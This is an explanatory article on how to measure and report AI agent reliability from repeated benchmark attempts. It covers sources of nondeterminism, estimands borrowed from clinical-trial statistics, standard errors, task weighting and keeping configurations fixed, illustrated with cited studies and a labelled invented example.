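# Reporting the reliability of AI agents from repeated attempts: what is estimated, how it was sampled, and how uncertain it is

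## What repeated attempts measure

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by repeatedly acting in an environment and observing the result. The environment may be an order database, a web browser or a folder of source code. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. Ordinary software called the scaffold keeps track of the state of the work, gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together.

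Evaluators usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, and publish the percentage of tasks it completed. But the same agent can complete a task once and fail at it an hour later, even if nothing has changed. Many evaluators therefore have the agent attempt every task several times and report a rate over all the attempts, although this rate is hard to interpret.

### What happens in one attempt

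*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a detailed example of a customer-service agent handling a disputed refund. The scaffold gives the model a text containing the customer's message, the refund policy, the account history and a list of tools for actions such as looking up an order, issuing a credit or passing the case to a human. The scaffold interprets the model's output as an action, such as looking up order A173, and carries it out. It then adds the record returned by the database to the text, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of its budget of steps, time or money.

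A scorer, which may be a program, a second language model or a person, then determines whether the agent succeeded, usually by examining the state the agent left the environment in. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but in Anthropic's definition, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An attempt is one execution of one task by the agent, from a fresh start to a recorded outcome. Other authors call this a "trial", "run" or "rollout". A task consists of a specified problem, its starting state and its scoring rule, so a second attempt begins with the order database restored to its original condition and nothing left over from the first. The configuration is everything that evaluators hold fixed between attempts, including the model version, its settings, the scaffold, the tools, the budgets and the scorer.

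### Why the outcomes differ

The most familiar cause is a deliberate use of chance. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *T* is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when high and concentrates them on the top-scoring token when low. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy case with four possible next steps, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking a clarifying question and 1.9% of denying the request. So about one attempt in five would send the case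 straight to a human, given the same message and policy. Halving the temperature raises the chance of a lookup to 86.9% and cuts the chance of an escalation to 8.7%.

At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token, yet repeated attempts often still differ. Computers round when they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of adding. A server that processes many requests together in a batch may add in a different order when the batch size changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on a small language model. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 (0.19%) came out differently when made in a batch of 32 instead of alone, all where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. None of the choices changed when they were repeated alone. A long output contains many choices, so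 even a low rate of changes can affect many outputs. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, without its proposed remedy, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between the two conditions.

A changed token in a chatbot's reply may alter only the wording, but in an agent's loop it can change the next action, the observation that action returns, and every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this in two attempts at one programming task, both at temperature 0. The model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first attempt continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the second with a plan to check the source code more generally. In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory,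 found the right location and succeeded.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that develop web applications, compared two configurations that differed only in what followed a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed on the first attempt in one configuration and failed in the other. Live databases, web pages and clocks can add further variation where evaluators do not control them.

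### Probability, estimate and error

Because the outcome of an attempt is unpredictable, it is natural to describe an agent's performance on a task with a probability. The task success probability is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds under the stated configuration and scorer. It differs from task to task, and Anthropic gives 90% on one task and 50% on another as a plausible example. For the same task, it may also change with a new model version or a stricter scorer.

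None of this requires true randomness. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty stress that the rounding differences are fixed for a given batch shape, but the sender of a request cannot control that shape. Similarly, physics determines how a tossed coin lands, but nobody can predict the result.

People cannot observe a probability directly, so they estimate it from repeated attempts. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and counts 80 heads. The 80% is an estimate, a number calculated from observations to stand in for an unknown quantity, which here is the coin's probability of landing heads. Another 100 tosses of the same coin might give 77% or 84%.

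The standard error describes that scatter. If a great many people each tossed the coin 100 times, their percentages would cluster around the true value, and the standard deviation of the cluster (roughly, the typical distance from its centre) would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the coin's true probability of heads and *n* is the number of tosses. The person with the coin does not know *p* and so puts the estimate in its place:

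√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points.

The standard error of an estimate is thus its estimated standard deviation over repetitions of the assumed sampling. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such repetitions. For the coin, the common approximation is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 72% to 88%. The 95% describes the method rather than any one interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't, and the person who calculated it cannot tell which. The approximation works reasonably well for this coin but poorly when there are few tosses or nearly all of them land the same way.

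Both calculations assume that every toss uses the same coin and that no toss influences another. The first assumption is false for an agent on a benchmark, because the probability of success differs between tasks.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People use "reliable" about agents in at least three ways, and an agent can do well on one while doing badly on another.

In the simplest sense, reliability means a high success rate. An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts is more reliable than one that succeeds in 60%. Because the rate is an average, it doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time.

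That omission is the concern of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who treat consistency as one component of reliability, beside robustness, predictability and safety. They describe an airline's agent that grants a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, on the same request and under the same policy. Two customers in identical circumstances could receive opposite answers. Another agent might also have a success rate of 60% and yet always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Its operator could find the bad tasks and route them to a human. To separate the two cases, the paper takes the observed success rate *p̂* on each of *N* tasks and calculates

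outcome consistency = (1/*N*) Σ (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its attempts end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The agent with the fixed set of successes therefore has an outcome consistency of 1. If the other agent succeeded in exactly 60% of attempts on every task, it would have (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. (Evaluators can also ask how often an agent succeeds at least once, or every time, in *k* attempts, which are the measures pass@k and pass^k.)

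Consistency in this sense includes consistent failure. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 desktop-computer tasks five times each at its low reasoning setting. The agent earned full credit in all five attempts on 42 tasks, in four attempts on two tasks, and in no attempts on six tasks. Retrying those six tasks would help very little. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found only modest outcome consistency in 15 models on two other benchmarks. Astra is newer than any of those models, but the tasks and scaffolds also differ, so the contrast is only weak evidence that agents in general have become consistent.

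Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency needs a separate measure because current agents still fail. They accept that an agent that never failed would be consistent anyway and would not need one. They also grant that some uses call for variety, such as brainstorming, where an agent should not return the same ideas every time.

Identical outcomes also do not imply identical behaviour. On one spreadsheet task, all five of Astra's attempts earned full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. A scorer that checks only the finished spreadsheet gives all five the same mark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly concludes from a similar case that closely matching scores can be evidence of a stable scorer rather than of a deterministic agent.

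The remaining meaning of reliability is precision, which describes the measurement rather than the agent. A measurement is precise if repeating the whole evaluation would give roughly the same number, and the standard error is the usual measure of this. Bjarnason and colleagues tested precision on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten attempts at each task under each of twelve configurations. If they had made only one attempt per task, as most published evaluations of this kind do, a single configuration's score could have varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempts they happened to record. Published improvements of two or three points could therefore result from this variation alone.

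Estimates can be imprecise even when the number of attempts seems adequate. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of coding agent and model attempt one machine-learning task 52 times each. A single pairing's scores on the study's quality measure typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the whole spread between the six averages (0.0095). When two pairings were compared using three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

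An inconsistent agent can still have a precisely measured success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, 10,000 independent attempts are enough to estimate that chance with a standard error of half a percentage point, but the outcome of the next attempt will be no easier to predict.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a customer-service agent attempts each of 40 tasks ten times, for 400 attempts in total. The tasks come in eight families of five. A task family is a group of tasks that share a source, template, tool set or code base, so their results tend to be correlated. For example, five variants of a disputed refund would form a family.

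| Family | Successes in 10 attempts at each task | Successes in the family | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 on four tasks, 5 on one | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| B | 5 on all five tasks | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| C | 8 on all five tasks | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| D | 8 on all five tasks | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| E | 10 on all five tasks | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| F | 10 on all five tasks | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| G | 10 on all five tasks | 50 of 50 | 100% |
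| H | 10 on all five tasks | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| **All** | | **310 of 400** | **77.5%** |

The agent succeeded in 310 of 400 attempts, or 77.5%. No individual task or family has that success rate. The agent succeeded in all ten attempts on 20 tasks, failed all ten on four, and had mixed results on the other 16, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.69. Half of the 90 failures were on tasks in family A.

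*AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested one agent configuration five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent passed every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one and had mixed results on 16. The researchers deliberately picked a middling model to expose such variation, so these proportions can't be generalized to agents overall.

The entries in the table are estimates. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task succeeds in all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the perfect scores in families E to H do not show that the agent never fails on those tasks.

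The 77.5% could be read as the agent's average performance on exactly these 40 tasks, on customer-service tasks of this general kind, or on the requests that a particular company's customers will send next month. If most of those customers have problems like the ones in family A, the agent's average on their requests will be far below 77.5%.

How far anyone can trust the 77.5% depends on what it is supposed to estimate. The 400 attempts consist of ten at each of 40 tasks, and the tasks come in sets of five that may well share the same chance of success. Until somebody states what the figure estimates, we can't say whether the evidence amounts to 400 independent observations, 40, or only eight.

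## Stating the quantity to be estimated

The claim that "the agent is 77.5% reliable" could mean several things. Statisticians call the quantity someone wants to know the estimand, and the method of calculating an estimate of it the estimator. In the invented example, 77.5% is the estimate and "divide the successes by the attempts" is the estimator, but the estimand has not been specified.

### The parts of an estimand

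Clinical trials have the same problem, and medical statisticians have a standard way of handling it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, endorsed a guideline called E9(R1) in 2019. Its American edition is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guideline, researchers specify five attributes of an estimand before they design a trial:

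- the treatment, and any alternative to it
- the population of patients
- the variable, meaning the outcome they will record for each patient
- the handling of intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists at all (a patient may stop taking the drug, for example)
- the summary that turns individual outcomes into one figure for the population

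*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate the tools and skills of AI agents. It applies the same structure to agents and traces much of the ambiguity in that literature to missing attributes.

The agent takes the place of the treatment. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that one configuration's score cannot support a claim about the model alone. That claim needs more evidence, such as results for several models in each of several scaffolds. The claim must also name a version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a similar limit for experiments on the effects of access to AI, whose results extend only to the populations, tasks, settings and AI systems that the researchers specify.

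Tasks correspond to the patients in a clinical trial. Evaluators have to say whether the estimate covers the benchmark's own tasks, a wider set of tasks or a company's actual requests, and how much weight each task gets. Equal weights are common, but a company that handles a hundred refunds for every address change may want to give refunds much more weight.

Whether an attempt counts as a success depends on the scorer. Huang gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent attempts labelled by human experts. By the experts' labels, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, judged success, the best agent used GPT-4o. Success according to experts and success according to GPT-4o-mini are therefore different estimands, even for identical attempts.

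Interrupted attempts correspond to intercurrent events. Zhang's examples include infrastructure failures and attempts that use up their budget of steps or tokens. Evaluators can count such attempts as failures, repeat them or leave them out, and each choice defines a different quantity to estimate.

The last part is the summary, which for a plain success rate is the average chance that one attempt succeeds. Evaluators could instead measure how often at least one of four attempts succeeds. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Huang found that this change alone raised the scores of comparable agents by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

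A complete estimand for the invented example might be the probability that one fresh attempt by the stated configuration leaves the order database in the state the scoring rule requires, averaged with equal weight over exactly these 40 tasks. An attempt that runs out of budget counts as a failure, and evaluators replace any attempt that a server outage cuts off.

### How far the medical analogy goes

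The analogy holds best for the order of work. Under E9(R1), researchers start with the purpose of the trial, then define the estimand, and only then turn to the data and the analysis, so that the data they happen to collect do not determine the question. This order matters at least as much for agents, because evaluators often choose an existing benchmark and decide afterwards what its score means. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the agency's draft guide, which also begins by defining objectives.

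An estimand in E9(R1) describes the effect of a treatment by comparing how the same patients would fare under different treatments. One agent's success rate involves no such comparison. But the guideline also extends its principles to trials in which everyone receives the same treatment, so this difference need not prevent applying them here.

A bigger difference is that evaluators can repeat a task as often as they like, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to their original condition and treat them again. The estimand for an agent therefore has to refer to a probability of success on each task, which none of the five attributes requires. Zhang adds that evaluators must choose a unit, such as a task or a pair of attempts. When comparing two agents, they must also specify whether the agents' attempts are independent or share something, such as the seed for a random-number generator.

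*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) argues that the E9(R1) guideline sometimes confuses the quantity of interest with the method of estimating it. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents by treating the calculation "successes divided by attempts" as a definition of reliability.

### Three success rates

Let *p*(*x*) be the task success probability for task *x*, with the configuration, scorer and rule for interruptions already settled. If the benchmark contains *N* tasks, *x*₁ to *x*_N, then

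fixed-set success rate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ)

The task-population success rate covers the wider set of tasks from which the benchmark tasks are supposed to come. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that a random draw from this population produces task *x*, then

task-population success rate = Σₓ *P*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

The deployment success rate replaces those chances with *w*(*x*), the share of actual use that task *x* makes up:

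deployment success rate = Σₓ *w*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a small example of how far these success rates can differ. An agent has a 20% chance of success on one task and an 80% chance on another. The harder task makes up three-quarters of the task population, so the task-population success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. A benchmark with one copy of each task would have a fixed-set success rate of 50%. If customers sent the easier task four times out of five, the deployment success rate would be 68%. All three figures are correct for their own mix of tasks, so more testing would not remove the differences between them.

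In the invented example, if half of a company's requests resembled family A and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven families, the observed rates would imply a deployment success rate of about 49%.

### NIST's two accuracies

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. These match the fixed-set and task-population success rates, respectively. Their data come from 22 language models answering the questions in three benchmarks, rather than from agents carrying out tasks, but the distinction applies to agents too.

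According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This is because estimates of generalized accuracy include additional uncertainty from the selection of questions, and a different selection might have favoured the other model.

Suppose a second agent attempts the 40 invented tasks ten times each. It matches the first agent on every task in families B to H, but succeeds in nine of ten attempts at each task in family A. It succeeds in 350 of 400 attempts overall, or 87.5%, which is ten percentage points more than the first agent. If the 40 tasks stay fixed and only the attempts vary, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the second agent is almost certainly better on this benchmark.

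Now suppose that the eight families are a random sample from hundreds. The second agent leads by 80 points in one family and ties in the other seven, and another sample of eight might include no family like that one, or three. The spread of the eight differences implies a standard error of roughly ten points, as large as the agent's overall lead. The same 800 attempts are therefore clear evidence about these tasks but very weak evidence about tasks in general.

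### Which target to choose

The fixed set has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about untested tasks. Milletarì and Kundu note that enough independent attempts can make the uncertainty about a benchmark's own average arbitrarily small.

*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001), a paper on research into crime and punishment, describes a similar choice. Suppose researchers ask the women in one shelter for abuse victims whether they want restraining orders. If the purpose is to plan for those residents, the researchers can treat them as the whole population and need no inference about anyone else, but they learn nothing about future residents or other shelters. The same reasoning applies to an agent evaluation, except that it still has to allow for chance variation between attempts. A developer who wants to know whether an update has broken any of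 40 important tasks should choose the fixed set.

Most readers, however, want to know how the agent will do on the next refund dispute, which won't be among those 40 tasks. That is the reason to estimate the task-population success rate. Miller (2024) argues for this approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating a benchmark's questions as draws from a much larger unseen population so that evaluators can study the underlying skill instead of performance on particular questions. The resulting estimate is more uncertain, because even if we knew an agent's exact chances on the 40 tasks, we still wouldn't know its chances on all the others.

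When the tasks are drawn at random and weighted equally, the two targets have the same estimate, 77.5%, and only the uncertainty around it differs. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would naturally want the deployment success rate, but estimating it requires knowing what users will ask.

### Whether a population of tasks exists

Hardly anyone draws benchmark tasks at random, which is a serious objection to any talk of a task population. Authors may choose tasks because they are difficult, available, or easy to score automatically.

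Berk and Freedman argue that standard errors for a wider population mathematically depend on random sampling. Researchers with a convenience sample often imagine a population from which it could have been randomly drawn. Berk and Freedman call inferences to such a population "imaginary" because the population is defined only as "whatever this sample represents", which is circular.

They show the practical consequences of their objection with a simulation of probation officers who decide whether to cite people for violations. The chance of a citation is 50% if the previous case led to one and 10% if it didn't. Suppose a researcher sees 17 citations in 100 cases. The usual formula, which assumes independent cases, gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. In a second version, officers compare each case with one picked at random from the previous four. The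 correct standard error rises to 6.2 points, but the problem is difficult to detect because the correlation between successive cases is only about 0.12. Something similar could happen if a benchmark author writes each new refund task with the previous ones in mind.

Miller essentially replies that the assumption is useful. He describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, so he does not claim that anyone sampled from it. He also offers a correction for related groups of questions, which answers part of the complaint about independence. But Berk and Freedman's main point still holds, because a useful assumption can be false. Milletarì and Kundu are more cautious. They call independent draws a modelling assumption and accept that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model. They add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

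Another reply accepts that statistics can justify only part of the inference. In the statistics blog post *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, Jessica (2024) quotes the statisticians Cornfield and Tukey on a geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly and draws conclusions about all fruit flies, or even a larger group of insects. They compare this to crossing a river by two bridges that meet at an island. Statistics provides the bridge to the island, and knowledge of the subject provides the bridge to the far bank. Cornfield and Tukey add that it is often worth moving the island closer to the far bank, even if this weakens the statistical bridge. For an agent, that might mean testing it on a modest number of real customer requests instead of many artificial ones.

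One commenter on the post proposes studying how results vary with features of the people and situations, then extrapolating to the mix in the population of interest. Researchers would ask which assumptions a generalization requires, instead of whether a result generalizes. Another commenter doubts that the two bridges are so separate, since most statistical analyses already depend on knowledge of the subject.

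The objection is strongest when nobody can describe how a 41st task would have been chosen for the benchmark. It is much weaker when evaluators drew their tasks at random from a log of real requests, or when a program generates tasks from templates, because the population then exists and somebody else could draw from it. Evaluators who make a claim about a task population should therefore describe how the tasks were drawn or generated. Without that description, the statistical claim should cover only the fixed set, and extending it to other tasks needs a separate argument. It would be a mistake to reject the population, report the narrower fixed-set uncertainty and still make claims about customer-service tasks in general.

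### Counting tasks or counting attempts

Evaluators can average the tasks' success rates, which weights every task equally, or divide total successes by total attempts, which weights every attempt equally. Both methods give 77.5% in the invented example because every task had ten attempts.

Suppose the evaluators had made 50 attempts at each task in family A to study it more closely, with the same success rates as before. The total would then be 330 successes in 600 attempts, or 55%, even though the agent had not changed. The average of the 40 task rates would still be 77.5%. Unequal numbers of attempts can also arise by accident, for example when crashes remove attempts at some tasks or software automatically retries failures.

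Weighting each attempt equally makes sense when each kind of request appears as often in the sample as it does in real use. If a company scores every request its agent handled in a month, common requests appear more often, so the overall proportion of successes already reflects their share of the work.

Groups of tasks can also have equal weights. Huang discusses two leading entries on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, which solved 79.2% and 78.8% of its 500 tasks. Those tasks come from several code repositories of different sizes. Giving each repository the same weight would prevent the largest from dominating the score, but it would also change the quantity being estimated. In the invented example, weighting families equally would not change the score, since every family has five tasks.

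### One agent or two

An absolute claim, such as a 77.5% success rate, depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. Miller observes that a model's score usually has little meaning except in relation to the scores of other models. For two configurations *a* and *b*, the estimand of a comparison is

difference = Σₓ *w*(*x*) [*p*ₐ(*x*) − *p*_b(*x*)]

where the weights *w*(*x*) may describe the fixed set, the population or actual use. Both agents need attempts at the kinds of task that carry weight. If one of them never attempted any refund tasks, Huang points out, the data can't show which is better on a mix that includes refunds, unless somebody models the missing results.

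Comparisons also depend on what is held equal. If one agent has an extra module that uses more computation, someone deciding whether to switch it on wants to know the module's total effect, including that of the extra computation, while someone with a fixed budget wants to know whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. Zhang cites work on web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, who found that the gains from added components could disappear when the plain agent received a roughly comparable budget. They had raised the plain agent's limit from 10 steps to 15 and trimmed the web page descriptions it received.

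A ranking can therefore accurately record benchmark scores and still support few claims that one agent is better than another. Huang examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with 500 tasks, and required a lead of at least two percentage points for a clear winner. Only five pairs had one. For 39 pairs, the lead was too small or too uncertain, and for one, the conclusion depended on the weights. Under a stricter method that accounted for making all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

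### Six common claims

Every claim in the table requires a stated configuration, scorer and rule for interrupted attempts, in addition to the requirements listed for it in the last column.

| Claim | Estimand | What else to state |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent scores 77.5% on this benchmark." | Fixed-set success rate | The list of tasks and their weights |
| "The agent completes about 77.5% of customer-service tasks like these." | Task-population success rate | The procedure that would produce more such tasks |
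| "The agent will complete about 77.5% of our customers' requests next month." | Deployment success rate | The expected share of each kind of request |
| "Agent B is better than agent A." | Difference between their success rates with the same task weights | The target set of tasks, and whether the agents have equal budgets |
| "Model Y makes a better agent than model X." | Average difference between configurations that differ only in the model | The scaffolds that the average covers |
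| "The agent gets it right every time." | pass^k, the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks | The value of *k*, and the set of tasks |

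## Keeping the configuration the same between attempts

Ten attempts at a refund task estimate a single task success probability only if the agent had the same chance of success each time. If the model, the database or the time limit changed after the fifth attempt, the ten outcomes come from two configurations, and their average may not match the success probability of either one.

### The configuration record

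Evaluators can guard against this by writing down every part of the configuration before the first attempt and checking it again after the last.

| Part | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and dated version | The provider points a general model name at a newer version |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, or the token allowance for reasoning | The default setting changes |
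| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings | The provider ignores a setting |
| Prompts | The full text, including tool descriptions | The scaffold inserts today's date |
| Scaffold | Code version, rule for retries, method of shortening long histories | A software package updates itself |
| Tools and environment | Versions, starting state, network access | A website changes its layout |
| Simulated user | Its model, instructions and settings | The provider updates that model |
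| Budgets | Limits on steps, tokens, time and money | A slow server uses up the time limit |
| Hardware | Guaranteed processor power and memory, hard limits, number of simultaneous attempts | Other work on the same machine |
| Scorer | Version of the code or judging model, and its instructions | Someone corrects a scoring rule halfway through |

Reasoning effort and the simulated user matter more than they seem to. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a study of agent leaderboards, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) treat the same language model at high and minimal reasoning effort as two different models. On benchmarks such as τ-bench, a second language model plays an airline's customer. Its instructions for one task are to be terse and very persistent, and to ask about other upcoming flights after the agent's third message. Its exact words differ between attempts, so the agent's success probability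 is an average over the ways this customer might behave. Changing the customer's model would change that average even if the agent stayed the same.

Attempts can differ even when the configuration stays the same. The simulated customer may say different things in each attempt, as long as the same model produces them under the same instructions.

Evaluators can't control everything in the table. They can request a dated model version, but the provider may still change the software that runs it. Live websites are even harder to control. Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses 136 popular websites, includes a task to find used Audis made before 2015 and sort them by price. The listings change constantly, and a redesign could make the task easier or harder. Evaluators could save a copy of the site, but they would then be measuring performance on the copy. If they use the live site, they need to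 report the date of the attempts with the success rate.

### When one attempt affects another

Two attempts at a task are independent if knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other when the task's success probability is already known. The usual formula for the standard error requires independence, but several faults in an evaluation can make attempts dependent.

Suppose an agent saves notes on how it settled a refund dispute, and the evaluators restore the order database but forget to delete the notes. The second attempt then starts with the solution from the first, or with its mistake. A shared cache can also carry results between attempts if it returns a saved model output whenever it receives the same text. In the extreme case, nine of ten attempts copy the first. For a task with an 80% chance of success, the success rate estimated from ten independent attempts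 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. Ten copies of one attempt would make the agent look perfectly consistent, but the standard error would be 40 points, the same as for a single attempt.

Attempts can also affect each other by competing for resources. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send each minute, so one busy attempt can make another time out. Heavy load on a shared server slows every attempt running at the time, so those attempts tend to fail together. A model update or website redesign has a similar effect, because all the attempts after the change share a new success probability. A memory limit that applies to each attempt separately may lower the chance of success, but it doesn't make the attempts dependent.

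To clear state left over from earlier attempts, evaluators can start every attempt in a fresh container (an isolated space on a computer with its own files), with an empty memory and a newly restored database. These resets can't correct for a slow server or an updated model, but choosing the order of the attempts can help with those.

Suppose evaluators compare two agents on the 40 invented tasks, and slow servers on the second day lower either agent's success rate by ten percentage points. If the first agent makes all its attempts on the first day and the second agent makes all its attempts on the second, the second agent will look ten points worse than it should. With an interleaved order, both agents attempt every task once, in random order, before either starts a second round. The slow day then lowers both success rates by about the same amount, so its effect largely cancels out of the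 comparison. The effect doesn't cancel if one agent is more sensitive to delays, and each agent's own success rate is still an average over a normal day and a slow one.

A dated log of every attempt, with the model version, errors and running time, lets evaluators look for changes afterwards. In the invented example, each round of 40 tasks should produce about 31 successes. Suppose the first five rounds averaged 33 and the last five averaged 29. The total would still be 310 of 400, but if nothing had changed, the standard error of the gap between the two averages would be only about 1.1 successes. The four-success gap would be a good reason to check what happened after the fifth round, unless someone chose that dividing point because the gap looked large there.

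### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical attempts, because rounding still differs between batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that nearly all hosted models give varying outputs mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, changes (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). Some models don't offer the setting. Rabanser and colleagues used a temperature of zero where they could, but had to leave reasoning models at their providers' defaults.

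Bjarnason and colleagues compared a temperature of zero with each model's recommended temperature for six pairings of model and scaffold. In every pairing, scores varied at least as much at zero as at the recommended temperature. In one, the standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at zero, but ten evaluations at each setting are too few to establish that the difference was real.

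In the same scaffold, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 also reduced the share of tasks solved by DeepSWE-preview, a programming model, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators who lower the temperature to make results more repeatable may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one people would use.

People who run a model on their own hardware can remove the rounding differences by using calculations that give the same result at any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this but runs 34.35% slower on average. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a slowdown of 61.5%.

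In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that even this did not make agents repeatable. Using a temperature of zero and calculations of this kind, they had three small models attempt each desktop-computer task three times. If outcomes never varied, the average success rate would equal the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded. For one version of Qwen, the figures were 29.3% and 16.6%, and the other two models also had clear gaps. The remaining variation presumably came from the environment, where a screenshot taken at a slightly different moment may show a half-loaded window.

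### Anthropic's experiment with hardware limits

Hardware limits are among the least visible parts of a configuration. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. The benchmark recommends how much processor power and memory to give each task. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

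The discrepancy came from how the two systems enforced the recommendations. Software that runs containers has a guaranteed amount and a hard limit for each resource. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so its system could kill an attempt over a brief memory spike. The leaderboard's system allowed temporary spikes.

Anthropic then repeated the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same. The strictest setting, 1x, guaranteed the recommended amount of resources and allowed no more. The other settings allowed progressively more, up to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than at 1x. If the limits made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

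Up to about 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes, and beyond that they made the tasks easier. Between 1x and 3x, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but success rates changed by no more than chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost four points. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

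One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models first install a standard set of data-science packages. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Either limit is reasonable, but they favour different agents, so the memory limit is part of the estimand.

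Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the hard limit separately, with the limit high enough to prevent spurious crashes but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It suggests a 3x limit for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The recommendation is sensible, but "no more than noise" is a weak standard in a small experiment, where even a large effect can go undetected. Judging from Anthropic's figures, scores rose by about two points between 1x and 3x, which could be chance or a modest real improvement.

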